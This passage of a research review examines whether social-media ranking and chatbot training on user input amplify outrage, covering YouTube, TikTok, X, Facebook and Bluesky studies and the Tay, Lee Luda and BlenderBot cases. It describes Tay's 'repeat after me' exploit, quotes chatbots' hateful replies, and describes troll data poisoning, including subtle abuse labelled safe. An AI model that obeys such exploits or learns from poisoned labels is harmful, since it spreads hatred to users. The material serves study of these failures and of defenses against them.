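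*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in the second half of 2020 and which videos the site recommended to them. Only 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for four-fifths of the time spent on such channels. The viewers tended to have expressed resentment towards women or Black Americans in a survey two years earlier. The researchers' model predicted that people with the lowest score for hostile sexism would spend 0.4 minutes a week watching "alternative" channels, a milder category that includes men's rights activists, and that people with the highest score would spend 383 minutes.

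The researchers defined falling down a rabbit hole as following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and accounted for 0.01% of all the videos they watched. About half of the views of extremist channels came from links outside YouTube.

But when someone was watching a video from an extremist channel, 41% of the recommendations beside it led to extremist channels. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news videos. YouTube was evidently giving these viewers more of what they came for, which could strengthen hatred it hadn't created. Chen and colleagues also warn that the most susceptible people may have been radicalised before 2019. The survey of viewers' resentment dates from 2018, so it can't rule that out.

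*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) used automated accounts with different political leanings. The accounts received a great deal of partisan material, but it grew only slightly more extreme as they followed one recommendation after another. On the researchers' scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the average video score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the most right-wing.

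Neither the viewing records nor the trails of recommendations show what a person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to find out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used the viewing histories of 125 real people. Heavy viewers of far-right videos made up a much larger share of this sample than of the population. For each history, four automated accounts watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation or picking one at random from the homepage.

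On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. It did not change as the accounts watched more videos.

In a second experiment, pairs of YouTube accounts watched the same 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history. One account then continued with that history, while the other switched to a moderate person's. The first account's recommendations beside the video stayed almost as partisan as before, while the second's lost their far-right slant within about 30 videos. Its homepage changed more slowly and still offered a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. Because the accounts differed only in what they watched after the switch, the viewing must have caused the difference. The experiment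 is better evidence that recommendations respond to behaviour than any of the audits of X. It also suggests that the feedback loop can reduce far-right recommendations once a viewer loses interest in them.

In their experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured the political slant of channels, not how angry or frightening the videos were. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and covered only desktop computers.

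A newer audit, *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025), did look at anger, using software to score the emotions in text connected with YouTube videos at increasing depths of recommendation. Anger fell with depth for both Shorts, YouTube's short videos, and longer videos. For the longer videos, the content also became more neutral while the comments became more emotional. These results contradict the idea that recommendations everywhere become angrier, but they don't show what happens when a viewer keeps choosing the angriest video recommended.

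### TikTok in 2024 and 2026

TikTok's "For You" feed gives users less control over what comes next. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, created new accounts every week for 27 weeks before the election and completed 323 test runs. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then watched TikTok's recommendations for six days.

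Democratic and Republican accounts both received more attacks on the other party than praise for their own. Democratic accounts also received many attacks on Democrats (14.2%, compared with 5.8% for attacks on Republicans among Republican accounts). Praise for the opposing party was rare on both sides, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

The public engagement counts don't fit well with the explanation that TikTok learned to show attacks because they make people angry enough to watch. Attack videos had more views and likes in total, but about the same engagement per view as supportive videos. Supportive videos drew more comments per view. TikTok also has private data, such as how long people watch. The researchers conclude that they can't tell whether the cause is the algorithm, the supply of videos or something else.

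The timing is also evidence against a feedback loop within each account. Political recommendations jumped after the training videos and then declined over the following days, though they stayed above the level for untrained accounts. Recommendations became more partisan over the six months, but every week's accounts were new, so no account's history can explain that rise. More partisan videos, or more interest in them before the election, might explain it.

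In the most recent audit, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) created accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. In April 2026 the accounts scrolled through the feed, searched for terms related to harmful content, and scrolled again. Harmful content made up 9% to 44% of the feed before the searches and 35% to 56% of the search results. After the searches, the share in the feed returned to about its earlier level.

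So a search for something hateful may not be enough to change the feed. But these accounts moved to the next video after half a second to a second, which gave TikTok almost no viewing time to learn from. A frightened person who watches the same video twice sends a much stronger signal. The "harmful" category is also broad. Sexually suggestive videos were its largest part for every age and country, ahead of hate speech. The AI model's labels had only moderate agreement with those of human judges, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

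### Does the system create the demand or serve it?

The YouTube studies appear to show that the site's recommender is not at fault, while the audits of X and Twitter appear to show that the platform's recommender is. The researchers studied different platforms in different years, and they measured different things, such as far-right politics and anger, which do not always go together. Part of the conflict also comes from the baselines they used.

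Suppose that 8% of a man's chronological feed is hostile, that the ranking algorithm alone would give him 12%, and that 20% of what he chooses to watch is hostile. The algorithm amplifies hostility by 50% relative to the chronological feed and reduces it by 40% relative to his own choices. Both descriptions are correct, but neither explains why he chooses so much hostile content.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between a person's real viewing and the recommendations the person's "preference". This understates the recommender's influence. If someone always picks the most hostile of thirty recommended videos, the method attributes his whole departure from the average recommendation to him, even though the recommender offered him those videos. His tastes may also have come partly from recommendations he followed years before the experiment. Similarly, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble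 recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) points out that a viewer who subscribes to an extremist channel may have first discovered it through a recommendation.

The word "demand" is also ambiguous. In Twitter's experiments, the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, but participants in the 2023 audit said they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter was serving demand if the word means what people react to, but not if it means what they would choose when asked.

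The best way to measure how a ranking affects people is to randomly assign them to different feeds, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) argues that outside audits without a platform's cooperation should report only correlations. That is too strict for audits in which researchers control the accounts. If two accounts with the same history behave differently and then receive different recommendations, the behaviour caused the difference, at least for accounts like those.

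Nobody has yet used this method to isolate anger on X. Morosini and colleagues kept their accounts' behaviour fixed and varied the age, gender or location that X could see, which made little difference on average. A test of the loop would instead use pairs of accounts with the same profile and follows, where one lingered on hostile posts and the other on calm ones. The loop would be running away if the gap between their feeds kept widening for months, and would have settled if the gap levelled off. Angry replies are harder to test than lingering, because automated accounts would have to send them to real people. Morosini and colleagues' accounts posted nothing, partly to avoid affecting other users.

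Even that experiment would show only how the system responds to a taste for hostility. To learn whether it creates the taste, a platform could stop using angry replies to rank the feeds of a random half of its users. After several months, it would show both halves the same test posts. If the ordinary feed had been making people angrier, rather than only serving an existing demand, its users would reply with more hostility than the other group.

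## Field experiments that changed what people saw

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different feeds on working platforms. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the feed is the likely cause of any difference at the end. None of these trials isolated the effect of angry replies, but they show how people respond when the mix of posts they see changes.

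### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta and a group of academics ran the first large trials during the 2020 US presidential election. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users reverse-chronological feeds instead of ranked ones for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*).

These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But on both platforms they also saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content. Compared with these users' feeds, Facebook's usual ranking showed people more uncivil content but less political and untrustworthy content. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, political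 knowledge or other main attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that related experiments that reduced reshares, demoted like-minded sources or removed political advertisements also found no effect on polarization.

Critics have objected that Facebook changed its ranking during the study. If the changes made the ordinary feed calmer, Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with a milder algorithm than usual and would have underestimated the usual algorithm's effects. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as a general problem, since a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing. The two groups can still be compared because they were studied over the same weeks, but the result applies only to the ranking Facebook was using at the time.

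The chronological-feed study also only removed the algorithm. If the algorithm had already changed people in a lasting way, removing it for three months might have no measurable effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested both directions on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, chosen at random, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand. So the algorithm came on for some people and went off for others, while the rest stayed where they were:

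| At the end of the trial | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

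After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on resembled those who had used it all along, while people who had switched it off had changed little. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization or party loyalty.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the accounts people follow explain the result. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one showed 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal ones 3% more common. Some people who had just switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists. Because they still follow those accounts, they keep seeing the activists' posts if they later return to the chronological feed.

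To check this, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common there than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The estimate is rough because only 599 participants in the whole trial recorded their feeds at the end. Still, it is direct experimental evidence of part of a feedback loop on a real platform. The ranked feed changed whom people followed, which changed what X could show them later, even without ranking. It also confirms that audits can't treat a chronological feed as a baseline unaffected by the algorithm.

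The evidence concerns political leaning, however, and Gauthier and colleagues did not measure how angry or frightening the posts were. They also never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same person, so the claim that its effects persist rests on comparing two different kinds of user. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and keener on hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who choose a feed may differ in other ways, such as how much they like being in control. The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on come from about 1,200 people and seem to occur almost entirely among Republicans and independents.

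If the explanation is right, it would help account for the null result at Meta, because people there kept their friends and the pages they followed when the ranking was removed. It would also fit an earlier experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarized.

### Outrage on Bluesky

William Brady, who led the earlier research on how likes teach people to express outrage, avoided the problem of hidden algorithms by building his own. He used Bluesky, a smaller rival of X that lets outsiders design feeds for its users. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), his team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

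The engagement feed started with the most popular posts on Bluesky from the past day and week, then picked those most similar to posts the user had engaged with. The chronological feed showed new posts from across Bluesky and closely matched what people there were writing. A third, "diversified" feed held back toxic posts and very frequent posters.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% probably describes outrage.

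The election is a simpler explanation for the jump from 37% to 80% than an accelerating feedback loop. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December, and people who joined after 1 September expressed somewhat more outrage than earlier members. Their posts reached the chronological feed too, so a general rise in outrage can't by itself explain the wider gap. But if the most popular posts came to express more outrage than the rest after the election, a popularity-based feed would reflect this immediately, without gradual learning.

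The engagement feed also made people think that their network was more hostile to the other party, especially after the election, and underestimate how acceptable other users found toxic posts. Brady suspects that they saw toxic posts start quarrels and concluded that other users disapproved of such posts. Before the election, people with the engagement feed saw more toxic content than people with the chronological feed, yet their guesses of how common it was were lower by 3.75 points out of 100.

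### An angrier feed without angrier users

The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. A feedback loop reinforces itself only if the new output produces further reactions, and among these participants it apparently didn't. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or moralising posts.

The participants' feeds became angrier anyway because the software also learned from other people. Toxic posts were consistently more common among posts from strangers than among posts from accounts the participants followed. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from strangers were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from followed accounts. The researchers conclude that platform-wide popularity amplified toxic political posts more than each person's own history did.

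A small, active minority could therefore drive a feedback loop. They like furious posts, ranking by popularity shows those posts to everyone else, and the people who wrote them see the likes and write more. Most users would see the posts but contribute almost nothing to the loop. The mathematical model by Germano and colleagues depends on a similar minority.

The Bluesky trial couldn't test this larger loop because fewer than 700 people received each feed, far too few to change which posts were popular on a platform with millions of users or to give authors a reason to write differently. The researchers also asked participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, which may have hidden some differences in behaviour.

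The result also seems inconsistent with the 2022 browser experiment, in which people wrote less toxic posts after an extension hid toxic material. The results may differ because the extension also hid toxic comments and replies, which people are especially likely to answer in kind. The Bluesky researchers changed only which posts appeared in the feed.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

A trial on X changed the amount of political hostility in people's feeds and left most of the feed alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post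 with at least four of them counted as hostile. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds, or roughly one in ten of all posts, met this threshold.

After three days without any change, a browser extension began to reorder people's "For You" feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of the group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Small surveys inside the feed asked people how they felt at that moment, on scales from 0 to 100:

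| Compared with an unchanged feed | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |

The changes in anger are good evidence that hostile posts make people angrier as they read. The changes did not last; a survey after the trial found no difference in the emotions people remembered from the past week. But brief anger can still affect a ranking model, because the model learns from how people react in the moment.

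Adding a few hostile posts had about as much effect as removing nearly all such posts. This may be because the added posts appeared in prominent places, or because the estimates are imprecise. Removing hostile posts could plausibly have raised warmth by anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in the time people spent on X or in how often they visited, posted, replied, liked or reshared, though this does not prove that there was none. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and people who saw fewer reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in theirs. Likes differed in the same directions. Chance could explain each of these differences, but a platform testing the same change on millions of users could detect much smaller ones.

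The team also found that political posts drew more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts drew no more than other political posts. In the toy model, politics had an *r* above 1, while hostility within politics had an *r* of about 1. A ranker could therefore fill a feed with hostile posts because they are political. It could also demote those posts and lose little engagement if it kept the other political posts. The analysis was exploratory, and other studies found a substantial advantage for hostile posts, so the size of that advantage remains uncertain.

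### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and ran for longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. Their browser extension took the first batch of posts that Facebook, X or Reddit sent to a user's computer, passed it to a server and displayed the altered version. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking:

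| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
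| Diverse approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add news | Inserted stories on the user's topics from 95 credible, politically varied sources | −0.044 |

All five estimates were negative, and their combined estimate was −0.027. On a thermometer from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, as people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The trial found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

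The effects on use were small and differed between platforms. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray and colleagues infer that a platform's existing ranking does not always maximize the time users spend there. X, at least, could apparently have made its feed slightly less polarizing without reducing the time people spent on the site.

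Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds overall, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both rankings added posts from unfamiliar accounts, and the one that challenged stereotypes made room by removing political posts, some of which people may have valued. News is also often bad, which can make even a less polarizing feed less pleasant to read.

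The polarization result is believable but fragile. Stray and colleagues had ten primary outcomes, and the combined effect on polarization only just reached statistical significance. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups. But the extension did not work on phones, so participants still saw the ordinary ranking for part of their day. Changing the ranking on all their devices might have a larger effect.

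### Turning down the busiest accounts

These trials also tested possible remedies. Brady's diversified feed still favoured posts that a user was likely to engage with, but among political and social posts it raised constructive ones and lowered both toxic ones and those by "super-posters". Super-posters were people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, with the count restarting each day.

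The correction for toxicity can be very light. In a pilot with posts from May 2024, before they added the rule about super-posters, the researchers scored each post as follows:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × *T* + 1.02 × *C*) / (*T* + *C*)

*T* is the estimated probability that people would call the post toxic, and *C* the probability that they would call it constructive. The logarithm keeps a few very popular posts from dominating. The formula multiplies a purely toxic post's score by 0.965 and a purely constructive post's by 1.02, so a toxic post needs about 1,480 likes to match a constructive post with 1,000. This small adjustment cut the share of toxic posts in the top 250 from 4.3% to 2.8%, about the same as on Bluesky as a whole. It probably had such a large effect because many popular posts have nearly equal scores.

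In the live trial, the diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The scoring rule penalised toxic posts directly, so the trial can't show how much the limit on frequent posters would achieve on its own. Kellogg Insight isn't quite right to present the drop in divisive posts as a by-product of quieting extreme users that involved no judgement about content.

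That limit also left the diversified feed with slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, because super-posters wrote more constructive posts than other people as well as more toxic ones. A rule based on how often people post can't distinguish someone who picks fights all day from a reporter covering a long trial.

### Bridging and chosen values

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X already uses the idea in Community Notes, which users write to correct posts or add context. In the "diverse approval" ranking, a language model estimated, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each post. The post's score was the lower of the two estimates, and only posts scoring at least 3 qualified.

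Suppose an attack on Republicans has an estimated score of 5 among Democrats and 2 among Republicans, while a report on hospital prices has an estimated 3 among both. Adding the estimates would rank the attack first, by 7 to 6, but using only the lower estimate for each post ranks the report first, by 3 to 2. Under the second method, one side's enthusiasm can't make up for the other's dislike, so a partisan audience can't push a post to the top by itself.

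This method did not significantly reduce polarization, and it was the only one of the five that clearly reduced time on X. It also relies on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, which the team did not systematically check. A stricter version might hide a complaint that matters greatly to one group but is of little interest to everyone else.

The other form of bridging looks for qualities in the text, such as compassion. A ranking that only raised posts with these qualities had no significant effect on polarization. A version that also lowered posts with insults or outrage did have a significant effect, though the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Software can also misjudge these qualities. The researchers removed a detector for "nuance" after finding that it mostly measured comment length.

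*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tests value-based ranking, in which a language model labels each post for 19 basic values and users set how much more or less of each they want. The software then orders the feed using the labels and settings. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could usually tell which version of their own X feed followed their values and which was the original. This became harder when they adjusted several values at once, although the difficulty eventually levelled off.

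Such a system doesn't need to treat an angry reply as a request for more of the same. But the experiments tested whether people recognised their chosen feeds, not whether they felt less angry or kept using them. The researchers acknowledge that a platform or government could use the same controls to impose its own values on everyone.

### Why feeds changed more than attitudes

The trials changed feeds a lot, but feelings about the other party moved by at most two or three degrees out of 100, and sometimes not detectably. The null and positive results may conflict less than they seem. The figures Gauthier and colleagues report for switching the algorithm on imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations either way for their index of partisanship and polarization. The combined effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was only 0.027, so their trial could have missed an effect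 of that size.

The results also depend on what the researchers changed. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it removed some incivility but added political and untrustworthy posts, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, and users' feelings about the other party changed within a week. Some attitudes are also easier to shift than others. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events but none in party loyalty, which people usually hold for years.

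These trials hardly measured fear. Piccardi and colleagues asked about anger, sadness, calm and excitement instead. Stray and colleagues used a survey in people's feeds to ask whether reading the platform had made them "angry, sad, or disgusted" and found no effect, perhaps because few people answered.

None of these trials retrained a platform's own model for years on people's reactions to a calmer feed. The browser extensions altered posts after Facebook, X or Reddit had chosen them, and those companies kept training their models mostly on the reactions of people outside the experiments. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if the ranking changed for everyone, because politicians and other people who post would adapt to it. That is plausible, given what European parties told Facebook, but no trial has tested it.

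The Prosocial Ranking Challenge may help show whether platforms respond to changes in users' behaviour. Its researchers recorded 196 million posts and comments over six months, and two of their rankings only reordered what the platforms sent. If Facebook, X or Reddit gradually began to send users who saw these rankings calmer posts than the control group received, the platforms were probably learning from the users' changed behaviour. The researchers have left their results on the toxicity of the feeds for a later paper.

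## Case reports: chatbots trained on their users' messages or ratings

The field experiments changed what people saw but not the platforms' own models. Some chatbot developers have trained their software on users' messages or their ratings of its answers. In a few cases, we know a good deal about the training data, who supplied it and what the chatbot then produced. Most of these cases became known because a chatbot embarrassed its maker. Nobody counts the chatbots that learned from users without incident, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often such training goes wrong.

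### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, some praising Hitler, and Microsoft had taken it offline. There is little evidence that Tay learned anything, although it became the standard example of a chatbot that learned hatred from the public.

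Many of Tay's worst tweets were copies of what users had written. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) explained that anyone who wrote "repeat after me" could make Tay post whatever came next. On his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), doctoral student Russell Thomas reconstructed how people discovered this. At 11:00 on launch day, users of 4chan's /pol/ board, who enjoy provoking people, started a thread about Tay. They sent Tay abuse more or less at random for almost six hours, which by Thomas's reading did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the phrase, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on the board.

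Thomas first wrote that the repeated text had entered Tay's vocabulary and reappeared in other conversations. He soon withdrew this claim because he could find no example, though his search could have missed some because Microsoft had been deleting Tay's offensive tweets. He had not seen Tay's code, but in a later post, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, he argued that the repeat function was a fixed rule left in by mistake from an open-source chatbot library.

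Other tweets were Tay's own. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours it called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism. The Verge thought Tay was learning from some of the abuse. *TayAndYou*, a post on Smerity.com, suggests instead that the text Microsoft trained Tay on was toxic before launch, and that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. Its example is a witty reply that duplicated a month-old one word for word. One duplicate is weak evidence about 96,000 tweets, but training on old text from many people would explain why Tay contradicted itself so quickly.

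Microsoft could have settled whether Tay's model changed after launch, but it did not do so in any of the statements described here. According to Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), Microsoft disclosed on Tay's website that it had used anonymised public data and text written by staff, including comedians. In its first statement, the company said that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns", which implies that Tay was learning. A spokesperson then told eWeek, for *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of research, apologised and blamed a "critical oversight" for one specific attack. Vanian (2016) noted in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not explain the oversight.

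Tay is therefore good evidence that attackers can get a chatbot to publish hatred within minutes, but it does little to show that the model learned that hatred. The speed of the change doesn't establish whether Tay learned from its users, because a chatbot can turn hostile without retraining, as xAI's Grok did in July 2025.

A less famous bot than Tay is a clearer example of learning from users. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He read the logs and traced its racism against Asians to one vitriolic user. He left the bot running instead of wiping it, and after a few months of conversation with other people it was much less racist, though it still had occasional lapses. The other users' messages had diluted that one user's influence, much as the fixed mix does in the toy model. The account is an anonymous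 comment from a web forum, so it deserves only modest weight, although the developer had the bot's logs, which no outsider has for Tay.

### Lee Luda and other people's private messages

In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people talked to it on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. When users asked about lesbians, Luda answered "disgusting" and "creepy", according to Buaeri, in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. Luda also said that Black people looked creepy and, when asked about being disabled, that disabled people would have to die.

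Luda's sentences came from private chats on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. People had given these chats to two other apps run by Scatter Lab, Text At and Science of Love. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that the country's privacy regulator found the company had used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 people, to train Luda's model. The model selected each reply from a store of 100 million real messages by women in their twenties, rather than writing its own.

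When Luda called lesbians disgusting, it was probably repeating something a woman had once typed to a friend or boyfriend. She may have been writing about lesbians or about something unrelated, such as a cockroach. The model still selected the word as a fitting answer, based on what it had learned from billions of everyday messages. Luda is therefore a better example than Tay of software picking up the prejudices of ordinary people who did not know they were teaching it.

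But Luda's case was not a feedback loop, because the people who supplied the messages weren't talking to Luda when they wrote them, and nothing in the regulator's reported findings suggests that Luda's own conversations were used to train it. Some users also harassed Luda and tried to provoke it, and this probably affected which of its prejudices people saw.

Scatter Lab had tried to prevent this by filtering discriminatory terms whenever it found them during testing, but a list of forbidden words can't catch "disgusting", which is hateful only after certain questions. In The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021), the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, acknowledged the limits of keyword filters. He planned to train Luda on users' hostile messages so that it would respond to them better.

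The company suspended Luda on 11 January 2021, about twenty days after the launch. Four days later it decided to discard the database and the model, according to Koo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. In April the regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, for eight violations of privacy law. Asia Economy reported that a second version followed in October 2022, with software to detect abusive users and a system for penalizing them.

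Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that in June 2025 a Seoul court found that the company had not obtained clear consent and ordered it to pay each plaintiff up to 400,000 won. Scatter Lab appealed. The regulator and the court were dealing with privacy, not prejudice, but because of them we know far more about Luda's training data than about Tay's.

### BlenderBot: helpers and trolls

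In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States and told people that it intended to learn from them. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any reply, give a reason for a thumbs-down, and choose not to share a conversation. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the data and how the researchers used it to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. The shared data contained more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback.

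The researchers counted a conversation as "adversarial" if safety software flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. By that rule, 26% of the 227,637 conversations they analysed were adversarial. They also report that about 70% of participants had ordinary conversations and 30% had adversarial ones, in which people tested the bot's limits or sent toxic messages, although the researchers classified conversations rather than people.

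Paid workers then judged a sample of the messages:

| Judged by paid workers | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages that were good | 75% | 46% |
| Users' messages that were inappropriate | 4.8% | 23% |
| Bot's messages that were good | 86% | 77% |
| Bot's messages that were inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The users were eight to ten times as likely as the bot to write something inappropriate. Simply training the bot to imitate them would have made it ruder.

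The share of troublemakers varied with how the chatbot was publicized. Before the launch, Meta had recruited a few users through a small advertising campaign, and they were much less hostile. The divisive political arguments and the abuse arrived with the press coverage. Publicity may also partly explain why Tay, which Microsoft launched with fanfare, attracted so much abuse on its first day.

### How to spot a bad teacher

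A hostile user can do damage with ratings as well as insults, for example by marking a slur as acceptable. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to filter such people out. They gave a small model about 200 real messages, labelled as safe or unsafe by invented users, and tested how well it then judged new messages. Each invented user had ten messages on average. "Helpers" labelled every message correctly, while "trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

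The model got 4% of its judgements wrong when all of the users were helpers and 31% wrong when half of them were trolls. Guessing would get 50% wrong.

Their best filter for this kind of troll works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts. Train a model on all the parts but one and have it label the part left out. Repeat until every message has a label from a model that never saw it.
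2. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the model's. If the proportion exceeds a set limit, discard everything that user supplied.
3. For the users who remain, discard only the individual messages on which they and the model disagree.

If the limit is one half and a user's labels clash with the model's on seven messages out of ten, the filter removes all ten, but if they clash on only two, it removes just those two. This filter cut the error from 31% to 12%. A filter that ignored who wrote each message cut it to 19%, and an ideal filter that removed exactly the right data would have cut it to 8%. Judging the whole user helps because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly, while a single odd label may be an honest mistake.

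No filter worked against "gaslight" trolls, who sent only subtle abuse, without swear words, and always marked it safe. They raised the error to 21%. The filter that had done best against ordinary trolls raised it further, to 28%, and one that only removed whole users raised it to 38%. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse, so the model had nothing to check these users against. This gap is serious because people who sincerely hold a prejudice would behave in much the same way, expressing it politely and seeing nothing wrong with it.

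The researchers also tried the approach on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, and considering a user's other messages again worked better. They did not study repeated rounds of deployment and training, which they name as an open question because errors might compound or correct themselves from round to round.

### Did BlenderBot get better, and did it get safer?

Xu and colleagues first compared training methods on a small version of the bot, using a reward model, a second model trained to predict ratings, to evaluate the replies. It rated 83.3% of the original bot's replies as good, compared with 79.0% after training on everything users had written and 90.4% after training on the bot's own past replies, which the reward model had sorted into good and bad. For the bad replies, the researchers used a method that lowers the probability of each word relative to other likely words.

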